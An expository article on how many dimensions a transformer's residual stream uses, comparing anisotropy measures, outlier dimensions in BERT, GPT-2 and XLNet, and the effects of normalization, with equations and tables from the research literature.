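# How many dimensions a transformer's residual stream uses: anisotropy, outlier dimensions, massive activations and normalization

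## The residual stream and the ways of counting its dimensions

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. This vector has d_model coordinates, or d for short, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. All the information one layer passes to the next about a token must fit in these d numbers.

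The vectors do not spread evenly over all d dimensions, and researchers disagree about how uneven the spread is. In some measurements, almost all of the variation between tokens lies along one or two directions, while in others the residual stream is close to full rank, with appreciable variation in nearly every direction. Both results can be correct for the same model, because the studies use different measures and prepare the data differently. The question matters most to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes internally, because the number of usable dimensions limits how many separate properties of a text the vector can represent without mixing them up.

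### A running sum

The description of the transformer that interpretability researchers now commonly use goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model starts from an embedding, a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output with d coordinates and adds it to what is already there, so after L layers the vector for a token is

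$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{l} + f^{\,l}\right),$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding and $a^l$ and $f^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in layer l. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns $x^L$ into a score for each possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the same sum to split each score into one contribution per block, which works because the unembedding is linear.

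Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, what it writes stays there until a later block adds its negative, and blocks that write into different subspaces do not interfere with each other. An attention block contains many heads working in parallel, and each head writes into only 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can write into separate subspaces. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth. They expect this bandwidth to be scarce, because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the coordinates by a hundred to one, and so do the neurons in the later layers. They also saw hints that some neurons free up space. The input and output weights of these neurons point in nearly opposite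 directions, as one would expect if the neurons delete what they detect.

A coordinate is one entry of the vector, while a direction is any unit vector, usually a mixture of many coordinates. Leaving normalization aside, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This gives no reason for a single coordinate to be more special than a mixture of coordinates. Later measurements find that a few coordinates are special in trained models, so something outside this simple picture has to explain why.

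### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers mostly assume that a model represents a feature, meaning some property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction. If feature i has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the vector is the sum of the $a_i w_i$. A later block can recover feature j with a dot product:

$$w_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

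The second term is interference, the false signal that other features cause in the readout of feature j because their directions overlap with $w_j$. The term is zero if all the directions are orthogonal, but a d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably has use for far more than d features.

A d-dimensional space can hold only d exactly orthogonal directions, but the number that can all be nearly orthogonal to one another grows exponentially with d. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) bases its account on this fact. Two directions are nearly orthogonal if their cosine similarity (the dot product of the two unit vectors) is no larger in size than a small tolerance ε. The intuition is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space, unlike in a plane, are almost always close to perpendicular. Their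 cosine has mean zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions, and large deviations are extremely rare.

Because the number of nearly orthogonal directions for a given ε grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, losing the use of half of a residual stream's dimensions would reduce that number to roughly its square root rather than halve it.

Whether a network uses this room depends on how often its features occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features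 are seldom active together, so the network can tolerate interference between them and filter out small amounts of it with a nonlinearity. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. The toy network shows that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues are cautious about what carries over to real models.

### What the blocks receive

The blocks of a current language model do not take the running sum as it stands. Early transformers applied a normalization layer to the output of each block, but modern ones apply it at the input, a design with the name pre-norm:

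$$x^{\text{mid},l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l\!\left(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{l-1})\right), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l\!\left(\mathrm{Norm}(x^{\text{mid},l})\right).$$

(The formula omits the normalized vectors of earlier tokens, which the attention block also receives.) Each block takes a rescaled copy of the sum as input and adds its output to the unscaled sum. This design doesn't limit how large a coordinate of the sum can grow.

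Two versions of the normalization are in use. LayerNorm is the older:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates of this one vector, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, leaves out the subtraction:

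$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}} \odot \gamma.$$

In practice both also have a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Ferrando and colleagues describe LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, ..., 1), and dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it to length $\sqrt{d}$, so every token's vector lies on a sphere before LayerNorm applies γ and β. This removes exactly one of the d dimensions from the block's input, the all-ones direction. RMSNorm puts the vectors on a sphere of the same radius without the projection, so it removes no direction. Both discard the vector's length, and the effect of that on the features in the vector is harder to determine than the number of directions removed.

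Normalization also qualifies the claim that all bases are equal. The learned gains γ scale each coordinate separately, and LayerNorm treats the all-ones direction differently from every other. The gains are in theory a minor obstacle, since multiplying them into the weight matrix that follows leaves the function unchanged. Elhage and colleagues did this in the 2021 paper.

### Six measures

To measure how many dimensions the residual stream uses, a researcher runs text through a model, collects the vectors of n tokens at some layer and stacks them as the rows of an n × d matrix X. The researcher then chooses whether to centre the data by subtracting the average vector over all n tokens from each row. LayerNorm also subtracts an average, but it averages over the coordinates of a single token's vector rather than over tokens.

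Anisotropy is the general word for an unequal use of directions, and the measure that made it a topic in language modelling is the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens:

$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, introduced the average cosine similarity between random words as a baseline. It is computed without centring the vectors. A value of 0 is consistent with vectors that point evenly in all directions, and a value near 1 means they lie in a narrow cone. If two random words already have a cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word means those uses are unusually different.

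The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) averages these contributions over pairs of vectors to find how much each coordinate adds to the mean cosine. The averages show whether a high mean cosine, such as 0.9, comes from a thousand small contributions or a single large one.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the mean cosine does not measure anisotropy. Mathematically, a distribution is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction. This is a property of the covariance matrix, which stays the same when the whole cloud of points is shifted, whereas the mean cosine can change greatly. Moving any cloud far enough from the origin brings its mean cosine close to 1, and centring it brings the value to about 0, however unequal its variances. They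 illustrate the centred case with two-dimensional Gaussian clouds in which one axis has variance 1 and the other has variance 1, 3 or 75. All three score as perfectly isotropic by mean cosine. They also found that GPT-2's vectors are far from centred, with an average vector on a corpus of Wikipedia text whose entries range from −32 to 198.

The other measures start from the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of X. When the data are centred, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(n-1)$ is the variance along the i-th principal component, where the first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. So singular values behave like standard deviations and their squares like variances. The simplest summary is the share of the largest one:

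$$\text{largest share} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, compute this on centred data and call the result anisotropy. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) does the same for models that process images along with text. The word therefore has two meanings in the literature, and a layer can score high on one and low on the other. Ethayarajh uses the same ratio to measure how much of a word's variation one fixed vector could capture, but the written definition applies it to the matrix of the word's vectors without mentioning that the mean is subtracted first. Taken literally, that definition counts an offset as variance.

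A third option is to count how many principal components it takes to reach a fixed fraction of the variance, usually 90%:

$$k_{90} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i \leq k} \lambda_i \geq 0.9 \sum_i \lambda_i\Big\}.$$

Principal component analysis normally centres the data, and one way to count dimensions is to take the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. The threshold is arbitrary, and data spread evenly over d dimensions give 0.9d rather than d. The count can still be informative for data with a long tail of small components. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied it to embeddings of short texts that 15 language models had written on a common topic. A separate embedding model produced one vector for each whole text, so these vectors are not a residual stream. An earlier study had plotted such texts in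 two dimensions and described two clusters. The first two components held only 25–41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components.

The remaining measures try to give a number of dimensions directly. Del Giudice (2020) states the common idea: find the number of orthogonal dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the unequal ones in the data. Equivalent in what respect is the question, and there are several answers. The participation ratio is

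$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If D of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals D. Adding a component with a tiny variance barely changes it but raises the ordinary rank by one. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define it both with and without centring and use the centred version. Rudman and colleagues use a different formula for the dimension count in their proposed score, but it simplifies to the participation ratio, which they then rescale to run from 0 to 1.

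Small samples pull the participation ratio down. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this effect. When a researcher observes all of a language model's coordinates and samples only the tokens, the rule is 1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, a cloud that fills 999 dimensions evenly would appear to fill about 500. With millions of tokens, the error is negligible.

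Effective rank comes from signal processing, where Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it as the exponential of an entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^{\,g}}{\sum_j \sigma_j^{\,g}},$$

with g = 1. It also equals D when D singular values are equal and the others are zero. The definition applies to any matrix, so whether to centre is up to the user. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, centre their data, keep g = 1 and leave out the rare vectors with extreme norms. Others set g = 2, so that the $p_i$ are shares of variance; a post on the blog kexue.fm describes both exponents as frequent in the literature. They deserve separate names, and they seldom get them.

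There is some reason to think that g = 2 is closer to the original idea when X is a matrix of activations. Roy and Vetterli motivate effective rank with a two-dimensional Gaussian whose components are strongly correlated, and the effective rank of its covariance matrix is slightly above one. The singular values of a covariance matrix are variances, which correspond to the squared singular values of the data. In the theorem they use to interpret effective rank as a number of significant dimensions, the $\sigma_i$ are also variances of random vectors, not standard deviations. Using g = 1 is still legitimate, but it gives more weight to weak directions, so a reader has to know which value of g produced a given number.

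For any data set, the participation ratio is the smallest of these last three measures, followed by effective rank on squared singular values and then effective rank on singular values. The three are equal only when all the non-zero variances are equal.

All six measures are linear, meaning they treat the cloud of points as flat. Intrinsic dimension instead counts the coordinates needed locally on a surface that may be curved. Rotating the points doesn't change any of the six measures, so they can't be used to determine whether a dominant direction lines up with a single coordinate axis.

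### One loud coordinate, one constant coordinate

An artificial example shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose there are 1,000 independent coordinates with mean zero and a very large number of tokens, and that 999 of the coordinates have variance 1 while the last has variance 10,000, or a standard deviation of 100. The total variance is 10,999, so the first principal component holds 10,000/10,999, or 91%, and passes the 90% threshold by itself. The participation ratio is 10,999² / (10,000² + 999), about 1.2. The effective rank is about 2.5 when computed from the squared singular values, and about 723 when computed from the singular values themselves, one of which is 100 times as large as each of the other 999.

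The same data set can have 1.2 dimensions or 723, depending on the choice of measure, which a paper may mention only in its appendix. Without the high-variance coordinate, the participation ratio and both effective ranks are exactly 999, while the 90% count is 900.

If the loud coordinate instead has the value 100 for every token, two random vectors share that entry, and their other entries are unrelated. Their dot product is close to 100² = 10,000, each has a squared length close to 10,999, and their cosine is about 0.91. By Ethayarajh's measure, these vectors lie in a narrow cone. But centring sets the constant coordinate to zero for every token, and the variance is spread equally across the other 999 dimensions.

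The table also includes a case in which half of the 1,000 coordinates are always zero. Every row except the mean cosine uses centred data.

| Measure | 999 coordinates of variance 1 | The same, plus one of variance 10,000 | The same, plus one constant at 100 | 500 of variance 1, 500 always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Largest share | 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
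| Components for 90% | 900 | 1 | 900 | 450 |
| Participation ratio | 999 | 1.2 | 999 | 500 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 999 | 2.5 | 999 | 500 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 999 | 723 | 999 | 500 |

In the column with the loud coordinate, most pairs of vectors are nearly parallel or nearly opposite because that coordinate dominates both vectors. The mean cosine is zero because the two kinds of pair are equally common and cancel in the average. Without centring, the constant coordinate produces the same singular values as the loud one, so every measure based on them returns the same values for both data sets (91%, 1, 1.2, 2.5 and 723), even though 999 dimensions carry equal variance in the data with the constant coordinate.

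Looking at the individual coordinates would not always help either. Rotating the data so that the high-variance direction spreads evenly over all 1,000 coordinates gives each one a variance of about 11. No coordinate then stands out, but every figure in that column stays the same.

A constant offset need not reduce the number of features the vector can hold, because it adds the same amount to a feature's readout for every token, and a learned bias can subtract it. A high-variance direction interferes more. If a feature's direction has a cosine of just 0.05 with it, the readout picks up noise with a standard deviation of 5 against a signal of size 1, so an overlap that is harmless between ordinary features is far too large here. Keeping the other features exactly orthogonal to the high-variance direction avoids this noise and leaves 999 dimensions in which to place nearly orthogonal directions.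 A participation ratio of 1.2 does not reflect this remaining capacity.

When 500 coordinates are always zero, they carry no features, and the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit shrinks to roughly its square root. Missing dimensions differ from a mean offset, which can be subtracted, and from a large variance, which can be avoided, but people have described all three by saying that a model uses only a few of its dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues ran into a mild version of this confusion with their twelve topics. Texts about time formed nearly the tightest cluster by total variance, but they spread over more directions than almost any other topic by participation ratio and effective rank.

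## Why any two words look alike inside GPT-2 and XLNet

Before transformers, most language software used static word vectors. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe gave each word a single vector, so "bank" had the same one in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for every use of a word. Ethayarajh wanted to know how much these vectors change with context, and needed the similarity between the vectors of two unrelated words as a baseline.

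The vectors of randomly chosen words were surprisingly similar. Ethayarajh ran sentences from a series of text-similarity competitions through GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, and averaged the cosine similarity between random words' vectors at every layer. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8. It then climbed steeply, and in the last layer the vectors of two random words pointed in nearly the same direction. The vectors of BERT and of ELMo, which uses recurrent networks rather than attention, were also anisotropic by this measure. Ethayarajh described the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. Almost all the layers were more anisotropic than the input layer, so the cone seemed to be a by-product of mixing context into a word's vector.

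Because the vectors lay in a narrow cone, two words from the same sentence were no more alike in GPT-2 than two random words, and in the last layer different uses of the same word were barely more alike than any two words. The cone also suggests that the model leaves most of its directions unused.

### One coordinate out of 768

In *All Bark and No Bite*, William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel split the mean cosine into the contribution of each coordinate. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with a revised training procedure) and XLNet, another 2019 language model. All four have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The researchers sampled 85,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, in sequences of 128 tokens, and drew 500,000 random pairs from the sample.

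In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate supplies 99.0% and 99.6% of the mean cosine similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, the largest contribution from one coordinate is 76%, and the top three coordinates together supply 97%. These coordinates have values far from zero. The dominant one in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the average over all the others is −0.08. Word2Vec's largest contribution is much smaller, at 3% of a mean cosine similarity of only 0.13.

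Timkey and van Schijndel then deleted the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine and repeated Ethayarajh's measurements. The mean cosine no longer exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model. Uses of the same word were now more alike than random words at every layer, including the last layer of GPT-2. So the cone lies along a few coordinate axes, and those coordinates caused the apparent loss of word identity in the upper layers.

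### Offsets that also vary

A coordinate with the same large value for every token would raise all cosines by about the same amount. Differences between pairs would still reflect the other 767 coordinates, so cosine similarity would remain informative. To test whether the dominant coordinates behave this way, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosine of every pair with and without them, then squared the correlation between the two sets of values. A result near 100% means the dominant coordinates mostly add a constant, and a result near 0% means they determine which pairs look similar.

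| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation in cosine that remains without the top one | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
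| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

In the upper layers of the transformers, the dominant coordinates are far from zero and also vary a great deal. In GPT-2's last layer, these two effects appear in different coordinates. The largest contributor behaves mostly like a constant, since 82% of the variation remains without it. Deleting the next two as well leaves only 23%, so those two account for much of the variation.

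Euclidean distance gives a cleaner check because subtracting one vector from another cancels any offset they share, so only variance affects the result. In layers 7 to 10 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance leaves less than 4% of the variation in distance between tokens.

The values of these coordinates depend strongly on whether the token is a full stop and whether it comes first in the sequence, and have little to do with its meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions. The first token affects the geometry of Llama and Pythia even more.

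### Large values with little effect on predictions

Cosine similarity could still fairly summarize what a model uses if the same few coordinates also controlled its predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether they did by setting coordinates to zero, one at a time, in the last four layers of each model. For 10,000 predictions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and altered probability distributions.

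In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions only slightly. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on the output was less extreme in BERT, where removing certain outlier dimensions can seriously harm the predictions. Across the models, the dominant coordinates often affected the output more than an average coordinate did, but a coordinate's share of the cosine was a poor predictor of its effect.

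Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a coordinate by setting its gain γ and bias β in the LayerNorm to zero. The LayerNorm still divides by a standard deviation that includes the coordinate's original value, so a coordinate of size 180 still shrinks all the others even though its own output is zero. The experiment shows that later computations hardly depend on the coordinate's value, but it doesn't show whether they depend on its effect on the scale of the other coordinates.

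### Standardizing each coordinate

If a few coordinates with unusual means and variances cause the problem, standardizing every coordinate should fix it. This means subtracting each coordinate's mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this makes cosine similarity more meaningful by comparing it with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four standard datasets and represented each word by the average of its vectors in 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences.

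Standardization improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Without it, the last layers did much worse than the middle ones, and earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose general word meaning as they specialize in the training task. After standardization, the later layers did as well as the middle layers or better. They still contain information about word meaning, but it is spread over coordinates that contribute almost nothing to the raw cosine.

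Subtracting the mean without rescaling also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, one to three coordinates vary so much that they still determine the cosine similarity after centring. Deleting the top seven principal components failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and for GPT-2 no other number of components worked significantly better.

Standardization depends on the choice of axes, and it works here because the troublesome directions line up with single coordinates. If the same variance lay along one direction that mixed all 768 coordinates equally, standardization would change almost nothing.

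The correction still matters for some later models. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words such as "walk" that occur as both noun and verb. They averaged each word's vectors in each role, subtracted the overall mean, and measured how much of the difference between words lies along the direction that separates nouns from verbs. In the deepest layer of Pythia 1.4B, an open model from 2023, the share was 2.3% with raw coordinates and 0.55% after they divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. This corresponds to a fall in cosine similarity from roughly 0.15 to 0.07. With an ε of 0.1, word identity and part of speech would therefore pass the test of near-orthogonality only after the division.

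Houghton and colleagues removed the mean in both versions, so the change must come from unequal variances rather than an offset. The effect grew with model size within the Pythia family. It almost vanished in models of the same widths that another group trained on about a hundredth as much text, where the largest model had shares of 0.36% and 0.35% in the two versions. Other results hardly depended on the scaling, even in Pythia. For example, the part of the representation specific to a word in one role, such as "walk" as a verb, accounted for about 24% of the structure either way. Neither version is inherently correct, since the weights applied to the vector can also rescale its coordinates.

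### Does attention cause the cone?

The first widely cited explanation for the cone blamed rare words. A language model scores each possible next token k by the dot product of its unembedding vector $w_k$ with the final vector h, and turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes $w_k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = -\eta\,(p_k - y_k)\,h,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its vector away from the current h. If the h vectors have a direction in common, all rare tokens drift the opposite way together. Many models use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, in which case the drift also reaches the input.

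Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that rare words cannot fully explain anisotropy. They measured the mean cosine in models that read characters or bytes instead of words, which should make rare tokens much less of a problem. All of these models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that both read and predict characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic. Most transformers trained on other kinds of data were also clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. In three speech models, the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer, whereas the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within 0.04 of zero. Most convolutional image networks, which process images with local filters, were close to isotropic.

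Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself favours the cone. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, compares them with dot products, and turns the results into weights with a softmax. To concentrate its weights on a few tokens, the head needs dot products that are large in magnitude. Godey and colleagues fed an untrained BERT layer with random token embeddings and added the same random vector to all of them. As they made this vector longer, the dot products moved away from zero and the attention became more concentrated. The outputs were slightly more anisotropic than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector.

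Godey and colleagues then followed BERT through training, using copies saved at different stages. The average query and the average key in a head came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late layers. The dot products of queries and keys grew, and attention became sharper. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they do not prove that sharp attention needs anisotropic queries and keys. The queries and keys of a head are also only 64-dimensional projections of the residual stream.

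The claim that anisotropy is "inherent" to transformers is hard to defend because there are exceptions. The image transformers MiT and ViT both use attention, yet MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had a low mean cosine in all layers. Ethayarajh also found a cone in ELMo, which has no self-attention. Machina and Mercer replied directly in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), with the larger Pythia models as their counterexample. A low mean cosine in Pythia would be compatible with the unequal variances that Houghton and colleagues found. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that transformers often become anisotropic and that attention may encourage it. Attention alone also can't explain why the cone in GPT-2 and XLNet lines up with individual coordinates, since rotating the vectors and the attention weights together leaves every dot product the same.

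A second disagreement is about whether the cone is a shared offset. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, an earlier version of the work, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) compared each layer's mean cosine similarity with the length of its average vector. They found no significant correlation in several models and concluded that a common drift does not always explain anisotropy. The 2024 version repeats the test but reports the opposite pattern for image models, with the correlation generally present in the transformers and absent in the convolutional networks.

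The test is not well suited to the question. Scale every token's vector to length 1 and call the average of these unit vectors $\bar u$. For a large sample,

$$\text{mean cosine} \approx \|\bar u\|^2.$$

A high mean cosine always means that the tokens share a direction. The length of the unscaled average vector also depends on how long the vectors are overall, which changes from layer to layer. If the offset along the shared direction grows but all other components grow faster, the average vector gets longer while the mean cosine falls. The two measures can therefore be uncorrelated even when the offset is present.

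### Isotropy and accuracy

Static word vectors work better in several tasks after centring, so many researchers expected transformers to benefit from more isotropic vectors too. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021), Ding, Martinkus and colleagues evaluated the leading methods for enforcing isotropy and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. They explain this with a study from the same year by Cai and colleagues, which found that the vectors are locally isotropic. The vectors form separate clusters, and those within a cluster spread out in many directions once its centre is subtracted. On this account, the model already uses its space well, so these methods have little to improve.

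Centring alone brings the mean cosine close to zero, so strong evidence of local isotropy requires a different measure. The same caution applies to a finding by Biś and colleagues (2021), which Godey and colleagues describe as nearly perfect isotropy once the average vector is removed.

Ding and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with the gains from standardization. Plain cosine similarity weights each coordinate by its size. A classifier trained on the same vectors can learn small weights for the high-variance coordinates and a bias that cancels the offset, so it has less to gain from correcting the vectors beforehand.

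Some researchers now think that anisotropy can help. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work by Rudman and Eickhoff that uses a training penalty to control how evenly the vectors spread, and in which keeping or even increasing anisotropy can be better. It also mentions a possible reason: vectors that form well-separated classes for a linear classifier cannot always be fully isotropic. This evidence concerns a model's accuracy on particular tasks, so we can infer little from it about how many features the model's vectors can hold.

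### How much room the cone takes up

By the formula above, a mean cosine of 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer means that the mean of the unit vectors has a length of 0.94. On average, at least 88.5% of a token's squared length lies along the direction of this mean vector. The 767 dimensions perpendicular to it are still available, and a bias can correct the readout of any feature that overlaps with the mean direction.

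A bias cannot correct for the part of the dominant coordinates that varies from token to token, so other features have to avoid those coordinates. The four models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied each have one to five of them out of 768. Avoiding one coordinate lowers the exponent in the number of nearly orthogonal directions by about 0.13%, and avoiding five lowers it by about 0.65%.

The cone therefore accounts for the loss of only a few dimensions. The mean cosine cannot show whether the model uses the hundreds that remain.

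## Outlier dimensions in BERT and the role of the optimizer

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported in *BERT Busters* that setting two coordinates to zero throughout BERT destroys most of its ability to predict words. They called these coordinates outlier dimensions. By contrast, setting the dominant coordinates of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero in the last layers hardly changes the models' predictions.

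BERT has the older design, which applies LayerNorm after each block, so a layer ends with

$$x^{l} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(x^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid},l})\big).$$

This LayerNorm outputs the residual stream, so its gain $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$ directly control the size of coordinate j. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, has two of them, numbers 308 and 381 counting from zero. For RoBERTa, they had to lower the threshold to two standard deviations.

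### 48 parameters out of 110 million

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate by setting its gain and bias to zero in the last LayerNorm of every layer. Disabling two coordinates across 12 layers changes 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters. They then measured BERT's cross-entropy loss on its training task, filling in hidden words, using Wikipedia text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

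| Model | Parameters set to zero | Loss, full model | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outlier dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

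In BERT-base, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word falls from about 10% to about 1%.

Scores on language tasks fell too. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further on labelled examples of each task) and then disabled the two coordinates. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.1 to 56.2. The score on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, fell from 88.8 to 44.7. Disabling random pairs of coordinates changed either score by at most 0.3 points. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with five fine-tuning runs and found nearly the same fall on MNLI, from 84.5 to 58.4.

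Large parameters alone do not explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates with the 24 largest gains anywhere in the model, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling those with the 24 largest biases raised it to 3.42, while disabling the same two coordinates in every layer raised it to 4.53.

Disabling both coordinates before fine-tuning lowered BERT's scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task. After a short period of training, the other 766 coordinates can largely make up for the loss of these two.

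### Position, frequency or the task itself

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020), attributed the large values to BERT's positional embeddings, learned vectors that mark each token's place in the sequence. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights of the input embeddings, including the positional ones, and the large values still appeared in later layers. This shows that a trained BERT does not need the embeddings to produce the large values, but the embeddings could still have caused them to develop during training. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a stronger test by training a small GPT-2 without positional embeddings. Its outliers were about as extreme as those in the version with them. GPT-2 can still infer position because each token attends only to earlier ones, so the test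 rules out positional embeddings as the cause but does not rule out positional information.

Puccetti and colleagues favour token frequency as the explanation for outlier dimensions. In BERT-base, the sizes of coordinates 308 and 381 correlate far more strongly with a token's frequency in the training data than those of random coordinates do. For 381, the correlation is highest in the middle layers, and disabling the coordinate does the most harm in layers 4 to 6. For 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate harms word prediction most near the final layer. With both disabled, BERT predicts common words too often and rare words too seldom.

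The two coordinates also affect attention. Many BERT heads direct most of their attention to punctuation or to special tokens such as the separator at the end of a segment. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions, this pattern disappeared in the tenth layer. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with large values in these coordinates also tended to receive more attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of newer work, describes a similar mechanism in which extreme activations align a token's query and key vectors in particular dimensions, raising the dot products and drawing attention to that token.

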